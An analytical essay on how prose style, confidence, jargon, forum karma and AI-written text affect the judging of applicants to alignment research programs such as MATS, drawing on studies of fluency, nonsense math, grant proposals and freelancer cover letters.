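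Whether the penalty for overconfidence lasts seems to depend on the medium. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence shown in manner. The careers site Ladders summarises the results in *Study reveals the trick to expressing confidence*. Participants who read text messages from potential partners preferred the confident ones until they learned that both the confident and the cautious had performed poorly, and then they preferred the cautious. Participants who watched videos preferred partners who spoke loudly and calmly and kept eye contact, and still preferred them after seeing the scores.

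Application answers resemble the text messages, so an overconfident applicant should lose credit once the mistake is discovered. Interviews may be worse, because a calm and assured candidate might keep the interviewer's trust even after the interviewer's questions expose the mistake.

Participants in these experiments saw a score or learned a plain fact. Mentors in conceptual alignment research seldom have either before they choose their fellows, so they rarely find out in time that an applicant's confidence was misplaced. Suppose that a confident tone gains an applicant 1 mark if nobody finds an error and loses them 4 marks if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is below one in five, an applicant who hedges honestly would get a lower mark on average than one who sounds sure, even though mentors punish exposed overconfidence severely.

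Mentors can raise that chance a little by checking minor claims. The witnesses' mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it still changed whom the students believed about it. Likewise, a mentor may be unable to check an applicant's main argument but can look up whether a paper found what the applicant confidently says it found. If it didn't, the applicant's other confident claims deserve less trust. The check takes time, though, and many vague answers contain nothing to look up.

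### From students and teachers to alignment mentors

Mentors will probably do better than the people in these experiments, because they know the subject and will have to work with whomever they choose, whereas Dr. Fox's audience had nothing at stake. A later interview may also reveal that a smooth writer has little to say, but an applicant whom the first reader rejected for clumsy prose doesn't get an interview.

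Expertise may also protect less than it seems to. Dr. Fox's listeners were well educated, but not in mathematical game theory, and a mentor is in a similar position when an applicant uses economics or logic from outside the mentor's own work. Experience in marking did not protect the 150 teachers either.

The essay experiments seem the best guide, and they support the modest conclusion that visible flaws lower the marks given to unchanged ideas. They are weaker evidence on whether elegant prose earns higher marks than plain, correct prose, which is the comparison that matters among applicants who all use a spelling checker. The lecture experiments vary something like elegance, but in speech. Both kinds of experiment compare marks across styles, so they do not show that style affects marks by making ideas feel familiar or true.

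No study has directly tested whether alignment mentors mistake ease of reading for a better argument. None of these experiments used alignment mentors, or asked anyone to judge a short conceptual argument on a question without a known answer. Such a test would not be hard to design. Someone could write smooth and plain versions of real application answers, have a second person confirm that both make the same claims, and randomly assign each mentor one version of each answer. Mentors would rate originality and soundness separately from the writing.

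An 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.24 standard deviations would require about 270 ratings of each version. The 100 mentors of the summer 2026 round could supply these by reading six answers each, or slightly more, since ratings by the same mentor are not fully independent. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would require only about 63 ratings of each version.

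## Jargon and mathematical notation as a show of understanding

Specialist vocabulary is harder for a judge to discount than neat spelling or a confident manner, because it is often a sign of some knowledge. A newcomer who uses a technical term correctly has probably read something about it, but may not have understood it or have anything to add.

### What the vocabulary does well

Technical terms save space. In alignment research, for example, a "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may not be the one its training rewarded. An applicant with 200 words for an answer can use that one term instead of two dozen words. The term also points to existing arguments, such as that a model's good behaviour in training does not prove that it has the intended goal, and the applicant can build on these without repeating them.

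Using the term also shows that the applicant has done some reading, since few people would come across it outside this literature. That matters to a mentor with ten or twelve weeks, because a fellow who doesn't know the existing arguments may spend much of the program rediscovering them.

A judge can probably learn more from seeing a term misused than from seeing it used correctly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the applicants who understand a term use it correctly, and that 60% of those who don't understand it also do, by copying the kind of sentence it usually appears in. Correct use is then only 1.6 times as common among those who understand the term, so it is weak evidence of understanding. Misuse is eight times as common among those who don't, at 40% against 5%.

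### Guessing the password

The alignment community has its own account of how people use vocabulary without understanding it, in two 2007 essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong. *Fake Explanations* retells a joke in which a physics instructor shows students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Asked why, the students suggest air currents, strange metals and heat conduction. The real reason is that the instructor turned the plate around before they came in.

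Conduction would normally make the near side of the plate warmer, so Yudkowsky objects to the students' explanation that it was cooler "because of heat conduction". If the phrase can also account for a cooler near side, it can account for any result, so it predicts nothing and is no more useful than "because of magic". A physicist who took some measurements could work out that the plate had recently been turned. Yudkowsky thinks the students' deeper mistake was believing they were doing physics because they were using physicists' words.

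In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* he blames schools, which reward students for saying the right words. A student who has heard about conduction, convection and radiant heat that semester knows that one of them is probably the answer, and that "I don't know" earns nothing. He uses himself as an example. At nine he was proud of knowing that light, sound and matter were waves. Years later he thought about the wave equation on and off for three days until he understood it, and realised he had never known what physicists meant by "wave". The phrase caught on and has an entry in the community's wiki, LessWrong's *Guessing the teacher's password*, so a newcomer can now pick up even this warning as a piece of vocabulary.

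Some commenters on *Fake Explanations* defended the students. One pointed out that heat conduction, unlike magic, is a real mechanism with testable equations. Another thought that a student who names conduction at least knows where to start. The reply was that anyone who knew the equations would see that they do not predict a warmer far side. A newcomer who names a relevant idea gives some evidence of ability, but much less than one who uses the idea to work something out.

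In a discussion of incentives, one commenter suggested giving 1 mark for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only for students more than 50% sure. Applications are more like Yudkowsky's classroom, because an empty technical term, like misplaced confidence, counts against the applicant only if the reader notices it.

Yudkowsky's test is whether the words change what someone expects to observe. This standard is hard to meet in conceptual alignment research, where the relevant observations may be years away. A weaker test is whether the claim rules anything out. For example, an applicant might say that a model passed its safety tests because it was hiding bad goals, but would also have blamed bad goals if the model had failed. That explanation fits either result. It would rule something out if the applicant added that the model should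 behave worse when it has reason to think nobody is checking.

### Two invented paragraphs

The following paragraph is invented, but its style will be familiar to people who read alignment forums:

> Sufficiently capable training processes may produce mesa-optimizers whose objectives diverge from the base objective. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a principled lens through which to reconceptualise this inner alignment problem. If a mesa-optimizer's objective is expressed over natural abstractions, interpretability tools developed on one model should locate it in another. This framework therefore opens a robust path towards scalable oversight.

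Besides "mesa-optimizer", the paragraph depends on five terms:

- The base objective is whatever training rewards.
- Inner alignment is the problem of making the model's own goal match the base objective.
- A natural abstraction is a concept, such as "tree", that many different learners would arrive at because the world makes it a useful summary. The hypothesis is that capable AI systems will mostly share such concepts with each other and with people.
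- Interpretability tools are methods for working out what a model represents from its internal workings.
- Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly.

The table restates each sentence without these terms.

| Sentence | In plain words | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training may produce a system with a goal of its own, which may differ from what training rewarded. | Repeats known work |
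| 2 | The idea that different systems share concepts is a good way to think about this. | Nothing, since it doesn't say how |
| 3 | If a system's goal is made up of concepts that other systems share, a tool that finds the goal in one system should find it in another. | A claim |
| 4 | This will help people supervise advanced AI. | Nothing, since no reason is given |

Only the third sentence makes a claim that a mentor could dispute. It may well be false, since two models could share a concept and store it in different ways. The "therefore" in the fourth sentence has little support, because the applicant hasn't explained how finding a system's goal would help people check its work. The first sentence is accurate and shows that the applicant has done some reading, but any introduction to the subject would contain it.

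A second invented applicant writes:

> I think there is problem with searching the goal of a model by a tool which somebody made on other model. A model can know a thing and not want it, for example it knows what is a bribe but bribes are not its goal. So if the tool finds the thing inside, I still don't know is it the goal. It is possible to check: train two small models in same game, one to collect the coins and one to avoid them, and I think the tool will find "coin" in both and show no difference.

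This paragraph has mistakes in every sentence and uses almost no specialist terms, but its distinction between what a model represents and what it pursues is a serious objection to the only claim in the first paragraph. It also makes a testable prediction, which would be wrong if the tool's results differed between the two models in a way that showed which one was collecting coins. The distinction is not new to the field, but an applicant who reached it independently has shown some insight.

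The second paragraph gives no sign that the applicant knows the existing work on this question, so a mentor may reasonably worry about the time needed to catch up. The first applicant may also understand more than their paragraph shows. Restating a text in plain words tests only the text, but an interviewer can ask applicants to restate their own writing.

Readers who know the field may also add ideas that the author never had when they restate a text. The table's version of sentence 3 is clearer than the original because it includes an assumption the original leaves out, that different systems share the same concepts. A mentor who has thought about natural abstractions for years will fill that gap without noticing and may credit the applicant for it. Someone who knew less would be more likely to ask what the sentence meant.

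### An equation that means nothing

People suspected academics of using technical language to cover a lack of ideas long before alignment research existed. Oxenham and Sutton (2015) recall in *Words and sorcery* that Stanislav Andreski accused social scientists of it in 1971. Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations, and tested this in an experiment.

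In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. Each rated the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, that presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects". He had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything the symbols could stand for.

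On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. Half of them saw the equation in one abstract and half in the other, so a difference in quality between the two abstracts cannot explain the gain. It depended heavily on the field of their degree:

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
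| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two gains were statistically significant on their own. Eriksson reports no effect among people with medical degrees, but a group of 16 is too small to rule out a gain of 3 points or more. The result for mathematics, science and technology is more certain, though a gain of a few points is still possible.

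Experience reading research did not seem to protect people, since the equation influenced those who had read more than 100 reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may protect readers, but Eriksson notes that he didn't test this and that the groups may differ in other ways. He also cites a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

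A reader could have seen that something was wrong without knowing any mathematics, by asking what "sequential effects" had to do with foragers or job seekers. Mentors could test notation in an application the same way, by checking whether the argument would lose anything without it. If an applicant defines a set of possible goals as *G* and never uses *G* again, the symbol adds nothing. This check won't catch an equation that the applicant uses but that rests on a bad definition.

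### Long words

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006), 86.4% of the 110 Stanford undergraduates surveyed admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two thirds had used a thesaurus to do this.

Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that using long words to impress readers backfires. In the first, 71 students acted as admissions officers for a graduate program in English, and each read an extract from one applicant's personal statement. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every third noun, verb and adjective with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, or one in which he had replaced all of them where he could. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original averaged 0.67, the version with some replacements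 −0.17, and the version with the most replacements −2.1.

An automatic thesaurus can produce bad sentences, so Oppenheimer also tried other methods. He gave each of 39 students one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler one thought the author more intelligent, whether or not they knew who he was. Oppenheimer then replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with short ones, and 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the new version and 4.26 for the original. If the thesaurus had lowered ratings only by spoiling the prose, replacing words here should have lowered them too. In a fourth experiment, a hard-to-read font lowered the rating from 4.50 to 4.04 with no change to the words.

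The evidence is weaker than the paper makes it sound. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Two-sided tests recalculated from the printed statistics give p-values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10 for these four experiments. But all four results point the same way, so together they are better evidence than any one of them alone.

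Readers in these experiments marked authors down for needless long words, not for long words in general. Oppenheimer cites earlier research that found that students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have better exam grades. A large vocabulary may therefore be a sign of ability, even though adding long words to a finished text makes its author look worse. He also warns that experts might react differently, because they find their own jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. If mentors react this way, the second invented applicant would lose marks for not using jargon as well as for the grammar.

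### Broad words and promotional words

Grant applications let researchers compare experts' judgments of proposals with what the applicants did afterwards. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied 6,794 proposals that life scientists in the United States submitted to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers did not know who had written them. The researchers called a word "narrow" if it appeared significantly more often in some topic areas than in others, and "broad" if it appeared at similar rates in all of them.

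Proposals tended to score higher when they used more broad words and lower when they used more narrow ones. Among funded proposals, however, those with more broad words tended to do no better afterwards, and they did worse on several measures, including publications and later grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

That comparison is a reasonable way to detect undeserved credit. Suppose two funded proposals both scored 80, but one got 10 of those points for its broad words. If broad words were a sign of a better project, the two projects should do about equally well. If they were only a matter of style, that proposal deserved 70, and its project should do worse on average. Kolev and colleagues concluded that reviewers may be too ready to believe broad descriptions. But their evidence is observational, and they describe the relationship between broad words and later results as "neutral-to-negative",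 so the undeserved credit may be small.

The preference for broad words also affected who got funded. Women received lower scores than men despite the anonymous review, and they tended to use narrow words more often. Differences in topic, publication record and earlier applications explained only a small part of the gap. When Kolev and colleagues also took word choice into account, more than half of the remaining gap disappeared, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. They had used only men's proposals to identify the words associated with high scores, so that women's lower scores could not influence which words they identified.

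They also measured each proposal's reading difficulty as a school grade level. Harder proposals did not get higher scores, but their authors later did better on almost every measure. Some scientific ideas probably need long sentences and specialised words, and the reviewers gave no extra credit for that style.

Promotional language, which praises the project, may be more informative than broad language. Peng and co-authors reported in 2024 that promotional language in grant proposals is associated with both funding and later impact. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that reviewers drawn to an enthusiastic proposal are not simply being fooled.

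### What could reconcile the findings

Obscurity helped in Eriksson's study and hurt in Oppenheimer's, perhaps because its effect depends on whether readers can tell that it is unnecessary. Oppenheimer's students knew the plain words that the long ones had replaced, and could see that the sentences were harder than they had to be. Many of Eriksson's readers probably couldn't tell whether the equation mattered, and gave the researchers the benefit of the doubt. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology presumably could tell, and on average they didn't rate the research higher because of it.

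Reading effort may also matter. Readers can skip an equation at the end of an abstract and still take it as a sign of serious work, but they can't skip long words that run through a whole paragraph. Participants in the two experiments also answered different questions. Eriksson's rated research, while most of Oppenheimer's rated an author or applicant. Giving the same readers both kinds of text and asking both questions would show which difference matters.

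The Gates Foundation results fit this explanation quite well. Broad words are easy to read, and claims that use them are hard to check. The narrow words that lowered scores are closer to what people usually call jargon. "Mesa-optimizer" would count as narrow by Kolev's definition, while "framework", "robust" and "principled", all from the first invented paragraph, would probably count as broad. If alignment mentors resembled the Gates reviewers, the broad words would raise that applicant's mark, not the jargon. But most mentors read applications in their own specialty, where narrow words are familiar and may help instead.

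Kolev and Peng are harder to reconcile, because they disagree about whether persuasive language predicts good work. The disagreement may arise entirely because they studied different kinds of language. A scientist who knows that a project is strong has more reason to praise it, and one who oversells a weak project may later lose credibility with colleagues and reviewers. Broad wording doesn't carry this risk, since nobody can show that a vague claim was exaggerated. The enthusiastic style that wins over grant reviewers may also win over readers of the resulting papers, in which case some of the papers' later impact would come from the writing.

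Either way, promotional language is probably a worse guide to a newcomer's work than to an established scientist's. Established scientists have some idea of how good a new project is, and a reputation to lose by exaggerating. Newcomers to conceptual alignment research have neither, so one who calls an argument "a novel and important contribution" may sincerely believe it because they haven't read the older posts that make the same argument.

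## Forum votes, research plans and mentors' ratings

Someone who overrates a well-written post or application may get a chance to reconsider. LessWrong posts keep getting votes and comments, and every winter the community reviews posts from an earlier year. In a program like MATS, the mentor gets to know the fellow over several weeks. If these later judgments reliably corrected first impressions, early mistakes would matter much less.

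### How karma works

Readers can vote a post up or down, and votes from readers with more karma can count for more. According to a table by the LessWrong user jimrandomh, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 10 from one with 25,000, and never more than 16. A post with 30 points might have three strong votes from users with 25,000 karma or 30 normal votes from new users.

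A user's karma is the total score of everything they have written on the site. Votes are weighted by karma, so people whose posts were popular in the past have more say over which posts become popular next. LessWrong's team chose this so that trusted users would have more influence than new ones. But if those users share a taste for a certain style, the weighting also favors posts in that style.

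Karma affects how many people see a post, because the home page ranks recent posts by a mix of score and age. Suppose two posts are equally good and one in ten readers upvotes each. If 400 people see the first and 100 see the second, they end up with about 40 and 10 points, and the whole difference comes from visibility.

The Alignment Forum is smaller and more selective than LessWrong. Its members are established researchers, and a newcomer's post usually gets there by being published on LessWrong and then promoted by a member or moderator. According to *Welcome and FAQ*, LessWrong shows a second karma score specific to Alignment Forum members. For a post on alignment, that score is closer to an expert opinion, but a newcomer's post won't have one unless somebody promotes the post.

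### What an upvote can mean

LessWrong's team asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, so a reader can upvote a post because it is funny, contains a good question or summarises a debate they had no time to read. Since 2022 readers have been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, but a post's karma still combines votes cast for all these reasons.

*Karma Police*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which uses similar software, argues that voting favours some subjects over others. Most voters are not experts on a given topic, so the posts with the most votes are those the median reader can understand and test. Specific criticisms that are valuable but hard to verify get fewer votes. In conceptual alignment research, for example, perhaps 40 people would care about an objection to one step of a technical argument, and only a handful could tell whether it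 was right, while thousands could enjoy a fluent overview of why alignment is hard.

The post also considers the reply that karma measures popularity, and should, because its purpose is to steer people towards posts they will get something out of. That is a reasonable defence of karma as a guide to what to read, but it doesn't help a mentor who wants to know whether the 80 points on an applicant's post are evidence of insight.

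### Votes that follow votes

Voters can see how others have voted, and this changes how they vote. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on a news site where users rate each other's comments. According to MIT News, the site is similar to Reddit and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers altered ratings at random, so they could see how readers treated the same comments under different scores.

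An artificially good rating made readers 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct an artificially bad rating. The effect of a good rating varied by topic, and part of it came from more people voting. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on its first votes.

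If forum posts behave in the same way, early overrating lasts while early underrating fades. But on LessWrong a low score also pushes a post down the page, so when a newcomer's clumsy post gets an unfair downvote, fewer people see it and correct the score. An extra 25% would turn a 40-point post into a 50-point one, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between posts.

Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes a small test run on LessWrong in 2012 with help from a few other authors. After publishing a post, the author flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, with a stock reason such as that the post was very interesting or not very interesting. A month later, the eight posts with stock praise averaged 44 points and the nine with stock criticism averaged 21. Without one very popular post, the praised posts averaged 33. A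 test that does not assume a bell curve gave a p-value of 0.11 with that post and 0.20 without it, so the result is inconclusive.

The result for the comments themselves was clearer. Gwern estimated that the stock criticisms scored about −6 on average and the stock praise about 0, although neither had any substance. Readers seem to have penalized empty criticism but not empty praise.

### The annual review

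*LessWrong Review* calls the site's annual review "kind of like our site's peer review process". The review is meant to examine posts when they are one to two years old, after the initial hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface. Users first nominate posts by voting for them, then write reviews for a month, then vote again. Each voter has 500 points, and a stronger vote uses disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, and a vote of strength 9 uses 45.

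*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives figures for the latest review. People wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Voters nominated 671 of them, 196 received at least one review and a positive total, and the top 50 went into a "Best of LessWrong" collection. The review had 94 reviewers and 363 voters.

When LessWrong published the votes from its first review, which covered posts from 2018, readers compared them with the posts' karma. The correlation was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that people had heavily downvoted because of its author. One reader thought the relationship was decent up to about 150 karma and unclear above that, and suspected that very popular posts had gained votes simply because they were already popular.

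*Karma Police* made a similar comparison for the Effective Altruism Forum, using a "Decade Review" in which users scored old posts. It compared the top 150 posts in that review with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, which the post counts as a passing grade. But more than half of the 150 review posts were missing from the karma list, and the calculation gave each of them an arbitrary karma rank of 1,000, so the number of missing posts is more informative than the correlation.

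These moderate correlations may overstate how well karma predicts a considered judgment. The people who vote in a review are largely the same people who gave the karma, and they can only vote for posts they have read, which are more often the popular ones. But the first LessWrong comparison may understate it, because it covered only about 75 posts that had already reached the vote, and leaving out weak posts tends to lower a correlation. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of karma with later citations.

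The review is probably better at demoting overrated posts than at rescuing underrated ones. A post needs somebody to remember and nominate it, and 4,155 posts from 2024 got no nomination. A newcomer's insightful post that ended its first week with 8 points is likely to be among them. A user also pointed out in the discussion of the latest review that posts need a review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one helps the post advance.

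Reputation can influence the second judgment as well as the first. The first review hid authors' names and randomised the order of the results. The organisers later dropped this, reasoning that people know who wrote a post once they start reading, according to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. The 2024 review again gave more weight to voters with more karma. Joe Carlsmith took first place and wrote six of the top 50 posts. He may well have deserved this, but a review with visible names can't separate the quality of his posts from his reputation.

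### The case for forum feedback

A newcomer without contacts in the field can publish an argument on a forum today and may get a reply by evening. The AI Alignment Forum tells non-members that it will accept or reject a submission within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. In the meantime, the text appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it. Few academic journals would respond that quickly to an unknown author.

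Criticism on a forum is also public, so readers can judge an objection for themselves instead of relying on a score. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* explains that LessWrong shows a one-line comment from a review beside each winning post, so that future readers will notice any serious disagreement. For example, a leading post on AI control from the previous review appears with a dissenting comment by John Wentworth. Public criticism doesn't always change minds, though. The organiser who announced the 2024 results wrote that at least one critical review had influenced their vote, but that few reviews did.

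Much of the field reads these sites, so the commenters may include some of the best-qualified judges. A mentor who reads the comments on an applicant's post can see whether a specialist objected and how the applicant answered, which an application alone does not show. The karma score is much less useful because it mixes specialists' votes with everyone else's. A newcomer's post may also not attract any specialists.

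### Research plans and mentors' ratings

Programs have a better chance to correct a first impression because the mentor sees the fellow work. The MATS admissions analysis compares several judgments of the same fellows. One comparison bears directly on writing, because reviewers score the research plan each fellow writes. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the initials stand for Scholar Research Plan and Final Research Plan) compares those scores with the mentors' ratings of the fellows and with whether the fellows later published.

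| Cohort | Plan score and mentors' ratings | Plan score and having published |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 (76 fellows) |
| 8th | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 (100 fellows) |
| 9th | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 (87 fellows) |

These are rank correlations, which measure how similarly two lists order people. A correlation of 0.23 means a fellow in the top half on plans has about a 57% chance of being in the top half on mentors' ratings. At 0.06 the chance is 52%. The analysis describes the correlations with publication as modest but generally positive, though they are about zero in its table.

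In the same analysis, agreement with mentors fell from cohort to cohort. The fall may be chance, since with samples of this size each correlation could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The three correlations combined give about 0.13, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.25. If the fall is real, it might reflect a change in what the reviewers were marking, because the ninth cohort's plans had a new and more ambitious marking scheme.

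Some of the disagreement must be noise. If two reviewers' marks for the same plan had a correlation of 0.5, and two mentors' ratings of the same fellow a correlation of 0.7 (both figures are invented), the correlation between marks and ratings would be only about 0.59 even if both measured exactly the same quality. Allowing for this would raise the correlation of 0.13 to about 0.22, which is still low.

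The rest has at least two possible explanations. Reviewers may have given credit for polish, while mentors, who knew the fellows, did not. Or reviewers may have judged a plan's central idea correctly, but the idea may have come from the mentor, whose rating reflected how well the fellow carried it out. The analysis similarly suggests that a plan's promise for reducing AI risk may be a different quality from research skill. Scoring the plans' prose separately would help to choose between these explanations, but the analysis has no such score.

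MATS concludes that mentors' ratings are the "cleaner instrument" for telling whether a fellow did well. That may be right, because mentors have seen much more of the fellow's work. But the low correlation isn't evidence for it, since it shows that the two judgments differ without showing which is mistaken.

### One impression or real ability

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis to test whether these ratings measure different things. This method finds the weighted average of the four ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. If the ratings were unrelated, that average would capture about 25% of the variation, and if they were identical, it would capture all of it.

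A single weighted average of mentors' four ratings, with roughly equal weight on each, captured between 60% and 69% of their variation in each of four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between two ratings. A second weighted average captured another 21% to 23%, so mentors separate the four qualities to some extent, but they mostly record one overall opinion.

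The analysis calls this a halo effect and says that it "is real". Its data don't show that, because fellows who are good at everything would produce the same pattern.

Ratings by two mentors who don't consult each other could help show whether fellows who execute well also know more, or whether a halo effect links the two marks. If one mentor's mark for execution predicted the other's mark for knowledge about as well as it predicted the first mentor's own mark for knowledge, the two qualities probably do go together in fellows. If it predicted the other mentor's mark much less well, a halo effect would be more likely. Some fellows did have more than one evaluation, but the analysis averaged them, which removes the information this test needs.

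Another reason to doubt that the ratings measure quality on a fixed scale is that their average barely changed as admission became more selective. MATS reports that it stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. Stricter selection may not have found better fellows, or mentors may rate fellows against what they have come to expect, in which case a stable average can't show whether fellows improved. Mentors also choose the people they later rate, so giving a low mark would mean admitting they chose badly.

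### What the applications predicted

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes a statistical model that predicts mentors' ratings of fellows from their original applications. The model explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort (57 fellows), 34% in the eighth (67) and 26% in the ninth (55). (The commentary gives a figure below 25% for every cohort, which contradicts its own table.) The model used results from a coding test called CodeSignal, level of education and counts of relevant experience. For the two later cohorts, it also used reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

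These percentages probably overstate predictive power, because a model with many features can fit a small group by luck. The ninth cohort had 55 fellows, and its model used seven to nine features, depending on how the experience items are counted. With random numbers in place of those features, the model would explain about 13% to 17% of the variation on average. In the seventh cohort, the model did about as well as random numbers would.

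Selection has the opposite effect, because MATS has mentors' ratings only for the people it admitted. Suppose 100 people apply to a program, of whom 30 have both good prose and good ideas, 20 have only good prose, 20 have only good ideas and 30 have neither. Good prose is useful evidence in this pool, since 60% of the good writers have good ideas, compared with 40% of the poor writers. Now suppose the program admits everyone with at least one of the two. Among the 70 fellows, 60% of the good writers still have good ideas, but all of the poor writers do, because they could not have been admitted otherwise. Someone who studied only the fellows would conclude that good prose is evidence against good ideas.

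This may partly explain what MATS calls the "CodeSignal paradox", in which the coding test predicts who gets in but has almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but the data would look similar if the test were useful and MATS had already used most of the information in its scores to choose the fellows.

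Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found the same difficulty in MD-PhD programs, which train doctors who also do research. None of the applicant metrics, separately or together, predicted performance in the program or later research effort, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths. Selection affects these results too.

The main limitation of the MATS model for judging prose is that none of its features measures writing or the quality of an argument. The results show that applications, as MATS scored them, only weakly predicted mentors' opinions, but not whether well-written applications did better or worse than they should have.

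### Publication as a yardstick

Later publication would be a useful independent check on mentors, reviewers and applications if it measured the quality of a fellow's ideas, but *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls it a narrow outcome that depends on many things after admission, such as the project and the fit between mentor and fellow. The ninth cohort was the last before summer 2026, so its fellows also had at most a few months to publish before MATS ran the analysis.

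Publication is an especially poor measure of conceptual work. The tracker behind the analysis counts papers and citations, but many alignment arguments never become papers. In a survey of earlier fellows, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 68% had published alignment work during or since the program, and that the most common kind was a LessWrong post, at 45%. A theorist who wrote three influential posts and no paper could therefore count as unpublished in the tracker. If MATS counted posts too, it would need a way to distinguish good posts from popular ones, and karma is the only score that nearly all posts have.

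## What AI-written text does to the signal

In the earlier calculation, polished prose raised the chance that an applicant had a real idea from 10% to 28%, because applicants with nothing to say found it harder to write that way. A chatbot can now give anyone a polished answer in seconds. Researchers have measured how this has affected cover letters and scientific papers, and the MATS data for summer 2026 show how common AI-written answers are among newcomers to alignment research.

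### When almost everyone can write smoothly

Suppose again that 1,000 newcomers apply and 100 of them have a real idea. With help from AI, 95% of the applicants with a real idea now submit polished writing, and so do 80% of the rest (both percentages are invented).

| | Polished | Unpolished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real idea | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No real idea | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

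Of the 815 polished applications, 95 contain a real idea, which is about 12%. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 3.5 to 1.2. Picking 100 applications from the polished pile would yield about 12 real ideas, compared with 10 from picking at random from the whole pool.

The change has some benefit. A judge who reads only polished applications now misses 5 of the 100 real ideas instead of 30, and most of the people behind those 30 were writing in a second language. But that judge has to read 815 applications instead of 250.

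Clumsy prose is now slightly stronger evidence that an application lacks an idea, since only 2.7% of unpolished applications contain one, down from 4%. This assumes that people with ideas use AI at least as readily as everyone else. If careful applicants tended to avoid it, rough prose could become a good sign.

### Cover letters on a freelancing site

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers cannot see who used it.

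A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it was tailored to the job, for example whether the writer had clearly read the post and understood the task. Clear English and a professional tone counted for less. The researchers also measured how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores. Among workers who were hired, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have valued the signal. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

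By spring 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, and scores no longer predicted five-star ratings. The new estimate was −0.01 percentage points per extra point (standard error 0.26), so an effect as large as the old one is very unlikely. Proposals from the site's own tool tended to score lower when they took longer.

With AI, the proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped to predict how well a worker would do the job. Time spent on the application still predicted a five-star rating about as well, but employers cannot see how long a worker took.

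Galdin and Silbert also simulate a market in which written proposals carry no information. They estimate that employers there would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This scenario is more extreme than what happened on the site.

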